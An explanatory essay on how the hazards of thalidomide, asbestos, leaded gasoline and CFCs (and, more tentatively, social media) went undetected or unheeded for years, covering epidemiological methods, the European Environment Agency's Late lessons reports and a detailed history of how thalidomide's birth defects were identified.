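# Unforeseen hazards of earlier technologies, how late they were detected, and what this means for assessing AI systems

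## What is an unforeseen hazard, and what does it mean to detect one late?

A hazard is a property of a product or activity that can cause harm, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. A harm is unforeseen if the people who put the product on sale did not look for it, either because nobody could have known of it or because nobody checked. Some products stayed on the market for years or decades before anyone established that they caused such harm. Well-known examples include thalidomide, asbestos, leaded gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Social media may be another, though researchers still disagree.

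Thalidomide was a sedative of the late 1950s that women also took for morning sickness. Thousands of women who used it in early pregnancy gave birth to children with missing or shortened limbs, and many of the children died.

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and manufacturers put it into insulation, brake linings and building board. Miners, factory workers and builders breathed in the dust, and some of them developed asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories like this one, reports about 3,000 asbestos deaths a year in the United Kingdom at that time.

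Refiners added lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. Everyone who breathed street air took in some of the lead, which lowered children's intelligence. In the agency's second collection, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Herbert Needleman and David Gee put the peak in the mid-1970s, at about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe.

CFCs were cooling fluids and spray-can propellants, and they were safer to handle than the chemicals they replaced. High in the atmosphere they break down and destroy ozone, the gas that screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The extra ultraviolet light reaches even people who never used a product containing CFCs, and the harm to their health is expected to be mainly additional skin cancer.

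Billions of people use social media, and most of the concern about its harms is about adolescents. Some researchers think heavy use causes depression, anxiety and self-harm, while others think the same evidence shows a small effect or none.

### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

A hazard may be called unforeseen because nobody could have known about it, because somebody could have found out but nobody looked, or because some people did know but those who made or regulated the product did not heed them. A manufacturer defending itself will naturally prefer the first explanation, so it is worth checking in each case which one the facts support.

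CFCs are the best candidate for a harm that nobody could have known about. *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, separates three states of knowledge. Under risk, people know all the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. Under uncertainty, they have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance, they don't know some of the possible outcomes. The chapter says CFCs were very probably a case of ignorance until 1974, when chemists proposed a way in which these gases could destroy ozone. But it adds that people knew from the outset, in the 1930s, that CFCs were artificial, lasted a long time and would spread everywhere. They could have worked out from this that if a problem appeared, it would take many years to go away.

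Thalidomide is mainly an example of failing to look for a hazard. Its manufacturer did not study what the drug did to a fetus before selling it, so it had no evidence that the drug was either harmful or safe for unborn children. The European Environment Agency editors found the same confusion in Britain's handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", where officials mistook "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". Veterinarians identified BSE in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves, but nobody began research to check this until 1989, and the research eventually showed that they did. Meanwhile, the government reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence of harm, although nobody was looking for that evidence.

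Some people knew about the hazards of asbestos and lead. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that where asbestos dust hung in the air of a workroom its effects were "injurious as might have been expected". In 1925, as leaded gasoline was coming onto the American market, many experts at a one-day hearing warned of its probable health effects. Such knowledge may never reach the people who make decisions, which the European Environment Agency editors call institutional ignorance. For example, MTBE, a gasoline additive that took over from lead, was introduced on the basis of expertise about engines and air pollution, and decision-makers disregarded the available information about its effects on groundwater. In other cases, decision-makers receive the knowledge but set it aside. The editors put asbestos among the cases where officials effectively ignored the warnings because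 of short-term economic and political interests, and calling that "ignorance" seems to understate the officials' responsibility.

Asbestos and lead also show how a known hazard can go unexamined. According to Needleman and Gee, almost no one except the industry and the researchers it paid studied leaded gasoline for several decades after its introduction. Nobody systematically monitored the health of asbestos workers in the early twentieth century, although people had recommended mortality studies and the techniques existed. As long as nobody tests a warning, a manufacturer can truthfully call it unproven.

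Social media does not yet belong under any of these headings, because specialists have not agreed that it causes harm. If they come to agree that it does, it will be hard to argue that nobody could have known, because people have worried about it so publicly.

### The stages of a delay

How late people detected a harm depends on which two of several possible dates we compare. In an invented example, a varnish causes a kidney disease twenty years after a worker first handles it.

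| Event | What happens | Year in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| General sale | The product becomes widely available | 0 |
| First harm | The disease or damage first appears | 20 |
| Early warning | Someone documents for the first time that the product may cause this harm | 26 |
| Recognition | Most specialists accept, on published evidence, that the product causes the harm | 35 |
| Restriction | Governments or makers effectively limit its use | 43 |
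| End of the harm | The last cases appear | 63 |

The recognition lag is the time from general sale to recognition, which is 35 years here. The response lag is the time from recognition to effective restriction, which is 8 years. Latency is the time from a person's first exposure to the appearance of their disease, which is 20 years here. Biology sets the latency, so closer attention can't shorten it. The recognition lag also depends on what people do. The varnish was making workers ill from year 20, but recognition took another 15 years because doctors didn't ask patients about their trade, nobody had started the studies, and specialists were not yet persuaded.

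So the recognition lag can be longer or shorter than the latency. If the varnish caused disease within nine months but nobody compared the patients' occupations, the recognition lag could still be 35 years. If a laboratory had found kidney damage in rats in year 5, and specialists had accepted by year 8 that the varnish would also damage people's kidneys, recognition would have come twelve years before the first patient. Latency sets a minimum for the recognition lag only where people wait for human cases, as they often do.

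Because of latency, cases also keep appearing after a ban. When the varnish is banned in year 43, everyone who first used it after year 23 still appears healthy, and their cases will keep appearing for two decades. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then the agency's director, described this in his preface to *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). He wrote that with both asbestos and CFCs, decades-long "pipelines" of unstoppable consequences were in place before anyone could have acted to stop further exposure.

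The table simplifies real histories. One product can have several recognition dates, because specialists recognize harms one at a time. The European Environment Agency, in the conclusions to its 2013 collection, dates the identification of asbestosis to 1906–1929, of asbestos lung cancer to 1955 and of mesothelioma to 1960. Restriction can also come before recognition. In London in 1854, the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a water pump in Broad Street and recommended disabling it, and the authorities removed the handle the next day. Most of the relevant scientists still believed that cholera traveled through the air, and the Royal College of Physicians had called Snow's theory "untenable". Robert Koch did not announce the bacterium responsible until thirty years later. Snow could act on a pattern of deaths without knowing the mechanism, and it helped that cholera strikes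 within hours of exposure, while asbestos diseases take decades to appear.

### How epidemiologists connect a product with a harm

Snow was practicing epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed among people and why. Its basic method is comparison. According to *Introduction to Epidemiology*, a textbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, epidemiologists form hypotheses by looking at "differences in disease and injury occurrence in different populations" and then generally test them with a cohort study or a case-control study.

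The comparison requires a background rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in people who were not exposed. Suppose that in a given year 4 in every 10,000 people who never touched the varnish develop the kidney disease, and 8 in every 10,000 varnishers do. The relative risk is the rate in exposed people divided by the rate in unexposed people, so here it is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. A relative risk of 1 would mean that the two rates were the same.

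A relative risk of 2 does not by itself show that the varnish caused any harm. Suppose the varnish is harmless and smoking is the real cause, with 10 cases a year per 10,000 smokers and 2 per 10,000 non-smokers. If three quarters of varnishers smoke but only a quarter of other people do, the overall rates are 8 and 4 per 10,000, and the relative risk is still 2. This is called confounding. A third factor that is associated with the exposure and also affects the outcome creates a difference or hides one. Investigators can correct for this by comparing people who are alike in that factor. In this example, varnishers who smoke have the same rate as other smokers. Investigators can only make such comparisons for factors that someone has thought of and recorded, which is why disputes over confounding can last so long.

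A cohort study begins with the exposure. Investigators take healthy people, some exposed and some not, follow both groups and count who falls ill. Oregon State University's *Study Designs Revisited*, a textbook chapter, recommends the design for rare exposures, since investigators can enroll the workers of one factory and compare them with the workers of another. The drawback is latency, because a cohort study that enrolled its first varnishers in year 0 would produce no results until year 20, unless the investigators could reconstruct past exposure from old employment records.

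A case-control study starts with people who have the disease and people who do not, and compares how many in each group had the exposure. Suppose 100 of 300 kidney patients once worked with the varnish, as did 60 of 300 people without the disease. The odds of exposure are 100 to 200 (1 to 2) among the patients and 60 to 240 (1 to 4) among the others, so the odds ratio is 2. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. Such a study is quick because the illness has already happened, but a badly chosen comparison group can invalidate the result. Investigators also have to suspect the right exposure beforehand. The CDC's *Designing and Conducting Analytic Studies in the Field* gives the example of a food poisoning study, which will probably not implicate the food responsible if the questionnaire leaves it out. The same is true of a drug or a solvent that nobody thought to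 ask about.

The outcome itself often prompts the first suspicion of a hazard. A signature outcome, such as mesothelioma, is so distinctive, or so rare without the exposure, that a few cases point to a cause. A common outcome, such as depression, has many causes and a high background rate, so extra cases do not stand out. People can detect a rise in a common outcome only if someone was already counting cases. Surveillance is the continuing collection of data on health, the environment or a product in use, whether or not anyone suspects a particular harm.

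### The two *Late lessons* reports

The European Environment Agency, which supplies environmental information to EU governments, has made the most systematic attempt to compare cases like these, in two volumes. The 2001 volume has chapters on asbestos and CFCs, and the 2013 volume has one on leaded gasoline. Neither has a chapter on thalidomide or social media.

For the first volume the European Environment Agency chose fourteen well-known hazards to workers, the public and the environment. It picked those about which enough was by then known to judge how governments and civil society had handled them. The editors put four questions to each author:

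- When was the first credible scientific early warning?
- When did regulators and others act, or fail to act, and what were the main things they did?
- What did this cost, what did it gain, and who bore the costs or had the benefits?
- What lessons could help future decisions?

The authors were specialists, and several had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote on CFCs, had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The editors acknowledged that most authors held strong views.

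The second volume added 20 case studies, according to PreventionWeb's publication notice, *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. The European Environment Agency chose the topics on the advice of the volume's editor, working with an editorial team, an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. This time the authors structured their chapters around seven questions, and other experts reviewed the chapters.

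Both volumes reached much the same conclusion. The European Environment Agency editors wrote that in many of the 2001 cases, adequate information about the hazard existed before regulators took decisive action. The delay was "certainly many years or decades", and in some cases more than a century. The agency concluded from the 2013 health cases, which included leaded gasoline, that there had been "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action". It added that businesses had been slow and sometimes obstructive.

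The editors picked hazards that had proved real, so the collection cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be right. Hindsight may also have influenced the dates given for the first credible warnings. The editors asked for judgments in the spirit of the times, but an author who knows the outcome can more easily see which old report was credible. A regulator in 1898 would have found Deane's paragraph on asbestos among her remarks on other dusty trades. Even so, when the first credible warning came several decades before the restriction, moving its date by five or ten years still leaves a long gap. A good part of what people call late detection was therefore late response. Jiménez Beltrán likewise wrote in the European Environment Agency preface that the lack of political will to reduce hazards seemed to matter even more in these histories than the lack of trusted information.

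## Why did these products look safe when they were introduced?

Three of the five products were introduced as safer substitutes. CFCs replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, asbestos replaced materials that burned, and thalidomide competed with sedatives that were deadly in overdose. Makers and buyers judged each product mainly on the danger they already knew about, which it seemed to reduce. The harm these products caused was of a different kind. With CFCs and asbestos, it came from the same property that had made the product attractive, while thalidomide's harm was less closely connected to its appeal.

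Leaded gasoline does not fit this pattern. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and refiners bought the additive because it reduced engine knock.

### CFCs and the atmosphere

Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?* lists the common refrigerants of the 1920s as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulfur dioxide, all corrosive and toxic, and butane, which is highly flammable. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had earlier discovered the lead additive for gasoline, looked for a better refrigerant and chose dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl₂F₂), the first CFC, which became known as Freon.

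Thomas Midgley presented the refrigerant Freon to the American Chemical Society in 1930. His employer, Charles Kettering, described the demonstration in *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr*, written after Midgley's death in 1944. Midgley filled his lungs with the vapor and breathed it out gently around a burning candle, which went out. A poisonous gas would have made him ill and a flammable one would have caught fire, so the demonstration addressed both dangers of earlier refrigerants.

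The animal tests were more demanding. In the last of them, according to Kettering, the experimenters replaced all the nitrogen in the animals' air with Freon, and the animals came to no harm. But Midgley had raw material for only three or four small batches, and every batch except the first killed the animals it was tested on, because of an unsuspected impurity. If he had started with one of the others, he might have given up on the compound.

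All this concerned people and animals breathing the gas in a room. For forty years, hardly anyone asked what happened to it after it leaked out. In 1972 the chemist F. Sherwood Rowland learned that the British scientist James Lovelock had detected another CFC, CCl₃F, in the atmosphere. Lovelock had found it in every air sample from a 1971 voyage between England and Antarctica. Rowland (2006) recalls in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* that the quantities roughly matched the total produced by then, so most of it had escaped and was still in the air. Rowland and Mario Molina, who joined his research group in 1973, set out to calculate where it would end up, though neither had much experience of atmospheric chemistry.

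The lower atmosphere normally gets rid of gases in three ways. Sunlight breaks up colored gases such as chlorine in about an hour. Rain removes gases that dissolve in water, such as hydrogen chloride, within a few months. Hydroxyl, a reactive fragment made of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, reacts with almost any molecule that has a bond between carbon and hydrogen. None of this works on CFCs, because visible light passes through them, they barely dissolve in water, and they have no hydrogen for hydroxyl to remove.

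Methyl chloride, one of the refrigerants that CFCs replaced, also contains chlorine. Unlike CFCs, it has carbon–hydrogen bonds, and hydroxyl destroys most of it in the lower atmosphere. Rowland gives it a lifetime of only about 1.3 years. It was more dangerous in a kitchen than CFCs, but much less of its chlorine reached the ozone layer.

A CFC molecule drifts around for decades until air currents carry it to an altitude of about 30 kilometers, above most of the oxygen and ozone. There it meets short-wave ultraviolet light that those gases absorb before it can reach the ground, and the light splits off a chlorine atom. Molina and Rowland estimated that the average molecule of CCl₃F would last 40 to 60 years, and that Midgley's CCl₂F₂ would last 75 to 150. In 1974 they published their argument about what the chlorine would do next:

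Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom, which sunlight steadily produces at that height, to form O₂ and release the chlorine atom. When the two reactions are added together, Cl and ClO cancel, leaving O + O₃ → 2 O₂. Chlorine acts as a catalyst because it destroys ozone and is then free to react again.

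The number of ozone molecules that one chlorine atom destroys depends on how often something interrupts the cycle. According to Rowland, a chlorine atom is about 1,000 times likelier to react with ozone than with methane, which would turn it into hydrogen chloride. On average, then, it removes about 1,000 ozone molecules before methane stops it. And hydrogen chloride holds the chlorine only for a time, because hydroxyl can take the hydrogen away and release the chlorine for another run. NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?* puts the total at "many thousands" of ozone molecules before the atom leaves the stratosphere. (Over the poles in spring, other reactions do most of the damage.)

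Without this recycling, CFCs would have destroyed little ozone. Molina and Rowland projected that if emissions continued at the 1972 rate, CFCs would reach several parts per billion of the air by the middle of the twenty-first century. Ozone in the stratosphere can reach 10,000 parts per billion. The loss would have been well under 1 percent if each chlorine atom had destroyed only one ozone molecule, but with the cycle they calculated an eventual loss of 10 percent or more. They also warned that because the gases take so long to rise, any effect would keep growing for some time after emissions fell.

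Midgley could not have known the chemistry by which CFCs destroy ozone. Rowland describes a 1969 symposium at which a leading account of the ozone layer still listed 17 reactions, involving just hydrogen and oxygen, as the only important ones.

### Why the lung cannot clear asbestos

Asbestos does not burn, and its fibers are strong and flexible enough to spin and weave. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, reports that manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from this "magic mineral" within twenty years of the start of mining in Canada in 1879.

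Asbestos fibers make good cloth because they are long and thin. They also split lengthwise into thinner fibers called fibrils. Gee and Greenberg describe a visible fiber as about 40 microns across (a micron is a thousandth of a millimeter), roughly the width of a human hair, and made up of about 2 million fibrils. Each fibril is therefore about 0.03 microns wide. Rubbing or cutting a fiber releases fibrils, and processes inside the body can too. Counting them accurately requires an electron microscope, so a workroom could look fairly clean and still contain a great many.

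Healthy lungs clear most dust. Coarse particles land in the nose and the larger airways, where a moving layer of mucus carries them out. The finest ones reach the air sacs, where cells called macrophages surround them and then digest them or carry them away. Asbestos fibers get past both defenses. How deep a fiber travels depends mostly on its width, so a thin one can reach the air sacs even if it is long. A macrophage is only about 10 to 20 microns across and cannot close around a fiber longer than itself. As it repeatedly fails to engulf the fiber, it leaks enzymes and reactive forms of oxygen into the surrounding tissue, causing inflammation and eventually scarring.

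The fiber's durability determines how long this goes on. A mineral that withstands furnaces and many acids also withstands the mild acid that a macrophage uses for digestion, so a fiber inhaled at twenty may still be in the lung at sixty. White asbestos (chrysotile) breaks down faster in the lung than blue or brown asbestos. Gee and Greenberg report a continuing controversy over whether it is less dangerous, but by 1986 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded that all three types cause cancer.

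Asbestos looked safe for a shorter time than CFCs did, at least to anyone who examined the dust. By the time Lucy Deane wrote her 1898 report, a government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged, glass-like particles. Customers who bought fireproof board saw a solid object that would protect their families, and they were largely right as long as nobody cut or broke it.

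### The thalidomide tests

The standard way to compare the toxicity of drugs in the 1950s was to find the dose that killed half of a group of animals. In 1956, researchers at the German company Chemie Grünenthal reported that they could not kill mice with thalidomide at all. Botting (2002), in *The History of Thalidomide*, gives their figures, in milligrams of drug per kilogram of body weight:

| Sedative | Result in mice, by mouth |
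|---|---|
| Phenobarbital | 300 mg/kg killed half |
| Glutethimide | 600 mg/kg killed half |
| Thalidomide | More than 5,000 mg/kg killed none |

For a 70-kilogram adult, a thalidomide dose of 5,000 mg/kg would be 350 grams. Patients in the first clinical report took at most 0.6 grams a day. Grünenthal's researchers proposed the drug as a sedative without the suicide risk of rival sedatives, and the company later advertised it as completely harmless.

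But a drug can only poison an animal if it gets into the animal's blood, and thalidomide hardly dissolves in water. The researchers knew this, yet they asserted that the result also showed "extremely low toxicity". They had not measured how much of the drug was in the animals' blood or tissues, so they could not tell whether it was harmless or had mostly passed through the gut unabsorbed.

George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, the company that sold thalidomide in Britain, got much the same result but interpreted it more cautiously. He wrote in *Pharmacological properties of thalidomide (α-phthalimido glutarimide), a new sedative hypnotic drug* (Somers, 1960) that the lack of toxicity "may be due to limited absorption". Some months later he tested a finely ground suspension in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal had just begun selling for children. Smaller particles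 dissolve faster, and this version was highly toxic to mice.

Botting takes that last result from a 1979 book by *Sunday Times* journalists and gives no lethal dose for it, so "highly toxic" is hard to interpret. Other evidence is consistent with the result. Somers later gave rabbits 150 mg/kg, many times a patient's dose relative to body weight, and found peak blood concentrations only three times those in people on normal doses. *Renaissance of Phoenix Drug Thalidomide*, a 2025 review, gives lethal doses of about 2,000 mg/kg by mouth in mice and only 113 mg/kg in rats. Because lethal doses varied so widely, a figure from one species and one preparation was a poor basis for calling the drug harmless.

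The toxicity tests in Midgley's and Grünenthal's laboratories partly measured the sample rather than the substance itself. An impurity made Midgley's gas look deadly although its toxicity was low, and thalidomide looked safe because Grünenthal tested it in a form that was poorly absorbed. Even a perfect test of this kind would have missed thalidomide's worst effect, which was on unborn children, because it counts deaths in adult animals soon after a dose. Poor absorption gave the drug a reputation for safety that made doctors willing to prescribe it to pregnant women, but it did not cause the birth defects.

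Better testing was possible at the time. Botting compares thalidomide with meprobamate, a rival sedative that Frank Berger described in 1954. Berger gave it to rats and mice by injection as well as by mouth, which partly avoids the problem of absorption, and looked for its breakdown products in urine. He also fed it to rats for 15 months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined the newborns. Thalidomide's suppliers later argued that companies did not normally test drugs on pregnant animals, and Botting says the meprobamate work proves them wrong. This one example proves that a company could do such tests, but not that most companies did. Botting was also defending animal experiments against critics who cited thalidomide, which gave him a reason to stress how poor the original tests were.

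### Social media and attention

The case against social media is similar, but here it is an allegation. An endless feed has no natural stopping point. Like and follower counts give people a reason to come back and check, and recommendation systems choose the next post partly by predicting what will keep that person watching. Companies developed these features to hold attention, and advertisers paid for that attention. In October 2023 dozens of American states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleging that it had designed such features to keep young people using its products compulsively. Meta denies the claims.

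If the allegation is right, part of the explanation is that time spent on a service is ambiguous. An hour counts the same whether someone enjoyed it or wanted to stop after ten minutes and couldn't, so a company that judged its features by hours of use would count both as success. Good novels also hold attention, so long use isn't itself evidence of harm. The measurement could hide a harm, but finding out whether there is one requires evidence about users.

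### Does the property predict the harm?

Most inert substances do no harm, so a product's stability is not enough reason to suspect it. Argon never breaks down, yet it is harmless at nearly 1 percent of the air. A window pane is harmless too, and it may outlast an asbestos blanket. CFCs caused damage because they also contained chlorine, which ultraviolet light released near the ozone layer. Asbestos caused damage because it also had fibers small enough to inhale.

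Cases picked because something went wrong also cannot show how often persistence leads to harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new chemicals are persistent, and 5 of those 100 turn out to be harmful, along with 5 of the other 900. Persistent chemicals would then be nine times as likely to be harmful as the rest, but 95 percent of them would be harmless.

Persistence is weak evidence that a chemical is harmful, but regulators screen for it mainly because it strongly affects how long people would have to live with the harm if regulators made a mistake. If emissions stay constant, the amount of a chemical in the environment levels off at roughly the yearly emissions multiplied by the chemical's average lifetime. A gas that lasts 1.3 years never builds up to more than about 1.3 years' worth of emissions, while one that lasts 50 years can build up to 50 years' worth. After emissions stop, half of the first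 gas is gone in about 11 months, and half of the second in about 35 years.

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, sets numerical thresholds for persistence and bioaccumulation. It classes a substance as persistent if, for example, its half-life in fresh water is more than 40 days, and as bioaccumulative if its concentration in fish or other water animals is more than 2,000 times that in the water. A substance that meets both tests and is also toxic becomes a candidate for strict control. If the half-life exceeds 60 days and the concentration ratio exceeds 5,000, the substance becomes a candidate even without evidence of toxicity.

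This screen would have missed every product in this section. CFCs are persistent, but they do not build up much in animals. The criteria cover only organic (carbon-based) substances, which leaves out asbestos. Thalidomide breaks down quickly in water that is not acidic, so it would not have counted as persistent. The EU has a more specific rule for mineral fibers. It exempts some insulation wools from classification as carcinogens if long fibers disappear from animals' lungs quickly enough, for instance with a half-life under ten days. This rule is probably a much better predictor because it combines durability with a known shape and a known way into the body.

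The current dispute is over PFAS, a group of thousands of synthetic chemicals used in nonstick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are among the strongest in organic chemistry, so they resist heat, water and grease, and some of them hardly break down in nature. One of them, PFOA, shows how a screening test can miss even the kind of chemical it was meant to catch. PFOA does not reach the bioaccumulation threshold of 2,000 in fish, because the fish test suits chemicals that collect in fat and PFOA binds to proteins instead. In people, however, it has a half-life of several years. European regulators classed it as bioaccumulative in 2013 based on evidence from humans and other mammals.

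In January 2023 five European countries proposed restricting PFAS as a group, mainly because the chemicals persist in water and soil, and nobody would be able to remove them if any later proved harmful. Manufacturers object that the group is too varied for this, and that some members, such as the solid plastics in medical implants, barely enter the body's tissues. That is a fair objection to treating all PFAS as equally toxic, but to answer the concern about persistence, manufacturers would have to show that a given product does not release persistent chemicals when people make it, use it or throw it away.

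## How was thalidomide found to cause birth defects?

In 1961, William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, and Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, separately noticed babies with a very rare limb defect and traced it to thalidomide, which the babies' mothers had taken early in pregnancy. By then the drug had been on sale in West Germany for about four years, and neurologists had been warning for two years that it damaged nerves in adults.

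### The first children

Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in November 1956 as an ingredient in a flu remedy called Grippex. In 1957 it launched the drug on its own as Contergan. Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* dates this launch to November, while other accounts date it to 1 October.

The first affected child was born on 25 December 1956. The father worked for Grünenthal and had received sample tablets for his wife. If the pregnancy lasted the usual time, she took them around the end of April 1956, about a year and a half before Contergan reached pharmacies. Nobody connected the birth with the drug until years later.

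In 1959 a Munich gynecologist named Weidenbach described a child with phocomelia of the arms and legs. In phocomelia the long bones of a limb are short or missing, so a hand or foot may grow almost directly from the body. Weidenbach found no similar case in the German medical literature, or in records going back to 1913 at a Bavarian institution for disabled children. He did not establish until 1965 that the mother had taken Grippex in the fourth or fifth week after conception.

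The pediatricians Kosenow and Pfeiffer presented two more children at a meeting of the German Paediatric Association in September 1960. The children came from the same small town and were born on 28 and 29 February, which suggested that something outside the family was responsible.

By 1961 the defect had become much more common. Wiedemann, a pediatrician in Krefeld, had seen four cases of limb deformity between 1950 and 1959, and then saw 13 in ten months, roughly forty times the earlier rate. He ruled out infection, radiation, contraceptive chemicals and attempted abortion, and concluded that a newly introduced poison must be the cause. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that the new type of malformation affected 0.17 percent of newborns in Hamburg, or about one in 600, while other malformations had not increased. This suggested that the rise was not due to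 doctors recording defects more diligently, since that should have increased the counts of other malformations too.

### Nerve damage as the first alarm

From April 1959 pharmacists and doctors told Grünenthal's representatives that patients taking Contergan had cold hands and feet, tingling and dizziness. That October a neurologist named Voss wrote to the company. He had diagnosed polyneuritis, an inflammation of many nerves, in three people who had taken the drug for a year, and he thought it might be poisoning their nerves. Grünenthal answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice", although its representatives had been hearing of them for six months.

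Voss described his patients at a congress in Düsseldorf on 30 April 1960, and other doctors then reported their own cases. One of them, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients. Grünenthal's representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. He refused, but the journal did not print it until May 1961, for reasons that remain unclear. By then Leslie Florence, a general practitioner in Scotland, had already described four patients in a letter in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960. They had taken thalidomide for 18 months to two years, and their symptoms eased but did not go away when they stopped.

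Botting counts at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage by the end of May 1961, when Grünenthal took steps to restrict the drug to prescription. These cases showed that the advertisements were wrong to call thalidomide completely harmless. They did not imply that it could harm an embryo, and the nerve damage usually followed months of use, whereas one or two tablets taken during pregnancy could deform a child. But the evidence of nerve damage helped Frances Kelsey in Washington, and later Lenz in Hamburg, who were asking about the drug's effects in pregnancy.

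### Kelsey's review in the United States

Kelsey was a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which on 12 September 1960 received the drug company Richardson-Merrell's application to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under the law of the time, the company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey never formally rejected thalidomide, but she found deficiencies in every part of the application, and then in several resubmissions, so the 60 days never ran out.

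The FDA heard about the nerve damage only in February 1961, although British packs had carried a warning since the previous September. Kelsey then asked about pregnancy, since the application proposed the drug for pregnant women who could not sleep. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, she had worked on quinine, a malaria drug, during the Second World War and had found that it crosses the placenta and that rabbit fetuses cannot break it down as adult rabbits do. She therefore already knew that a drug could be safe for a mother but dangerous for her fetus.

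Merrell replied that it knew of no problems, but it had tried the drug only in late pregnancy. Its published evidence was a June 1961 paper under the name of Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician. Nulsen later admitted under oath that Merrell's director of clinical research had written the paper, and that he himself had passed on his results by telephone, or perhaps over lunch or golf. Even an honest study of women in the last three months of pregnancy would have missed the harm, because a baby's limbs form much earlier.

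Kim and Scialli (2011), in *Thalidomide*, write that Kelsey was worried about nerve damage and about the possible effects of any active drug in pregnancy, and that nobody had yet attributed the birth defects to thalidomide. She did not discover the defects, but she treated the lack of evidence as a reason to wait.

Her caution kept the drug off the market, but patients still received it because companies could legally hand out unapproved drugs for "trials". Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having a child with deformities. The real number may be higher, since no law required doctors to record the drugs they gave out.

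### McBride's three cases

On 4 May 1961, at the Women's Hospital in Sydney, McBride delivered a baby with a blocked bowel and phocomelia of both arms. The hospital had about 4,000 births a year, and he had not seen the defect there in seven years as an obstetrician. A second baby with similar limbs was born twenty days later, and a third on 8 June. Three such births in five weeks were very unlikely to be a coincidence. McBride found from the case notes that the three mothers had received only one drug, Distaval, the name under which the British company Distillers sold thalidomide in Australia.

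Some accounts say that Pat Sparrow, a midwife at the hospital, suspected the drug before McBride did and that he took the credit. Botting credits McBride alone. A midwife on the ward would have been well placed to notice, but it is hard to establish who raised the suspicion first when it began in conversation.

On 13 June, McBride persuaded the hospital to stop using the drug. He tried experiments on mice and guinea pigs, but he had too few animals and no training in such work. He twice asked the professor of pharmacology at the University of Sydney to take over the experiments, but the professor thought the evidence was too weak to justify the cost. McBride also told Distillers' Australian representatives, who promised to inform the head office in London. The head office received the report on 21 November, more than five months after the hospital had acted.

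William McBride's letter appeared in *The Lancet* on 16 December 1961. He wrote that about 1.5 percent of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities. Botting calls this the first published record of the danger, but according to an account from Sydney University Press, Lenz had already published in a German medical journal on 22 November.

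### Lenz's case histories

Lenz had been looking for a common cause since early 1961, and for part of that time he went house to house with Karl Schulte-Hillen, whose son Jan had the defect. At first he did not suspect any particular cause. When he asked one family about new drugs, they listed ten, and Contergan was not among them.

On 11 November Lenz visited the parents of a girl born without arms, and the mother mentioned Contergan. The next day another father told him that he thought Contergan was to blame, because he had read that it could damage nerves. The James Lind Library gives a slightly different account, in which the clue came from a mother who had developed tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking the drug. In both accounts, the neurologists' warnings helped Lenz identify the right drug.

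Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November and spoke to Heinrich Mückter, its chief scientist, who earned a share on every package sold. Lenz asked the company to withdraw the drug immediately and repeated the request in a registered letter the next day. He argued that the company could not defend waiting for proof of harm, and that it should not sell the drug again until someone had shown it to be safe. That weekend he told a pediatricians' conference in Düsseldorf that he suspected a substance, which he did not name, of causing the birth defects. He warned that every month of delay would mean dozens more injured children.

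Grünenthal's representatives met Lenz several times over the following week. They asked for his files and would not rule out using them in a lawsuit against him. At a meeting on 24 November, they offered to add a label warning against use in pregnancy. After they left, regional government officials decided that a label was not enough and moved to stop sales. On Sunday 26 November, the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported the suspicion about the drug, and within hours Grünenthal announced that it was withdrawing it. The company told the West German medical association that press reports had "undermined the basis of scientific discussion". Distillers withdrew the drug in Britain at about the same time.

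The company withdrew thalidomide only eleven days after Lenz's telephone call. The James Lind Library says the company took years to give in, which fairly describes its response to the nerve damage but not to the birth defects.

Lenz also worked out when in pregnancy the drug did its damage. Later researchers refined his dates, and Kim and Scialli give these periods:

| Defect | Days after fertilization when the drug can cause it |
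|---|---|
| Malformed outer ear | 20–24 |
| Underdeveloped thumb | 21–28 |
| Arm defects | 24–32 |
| Leg defects | 27–34 |
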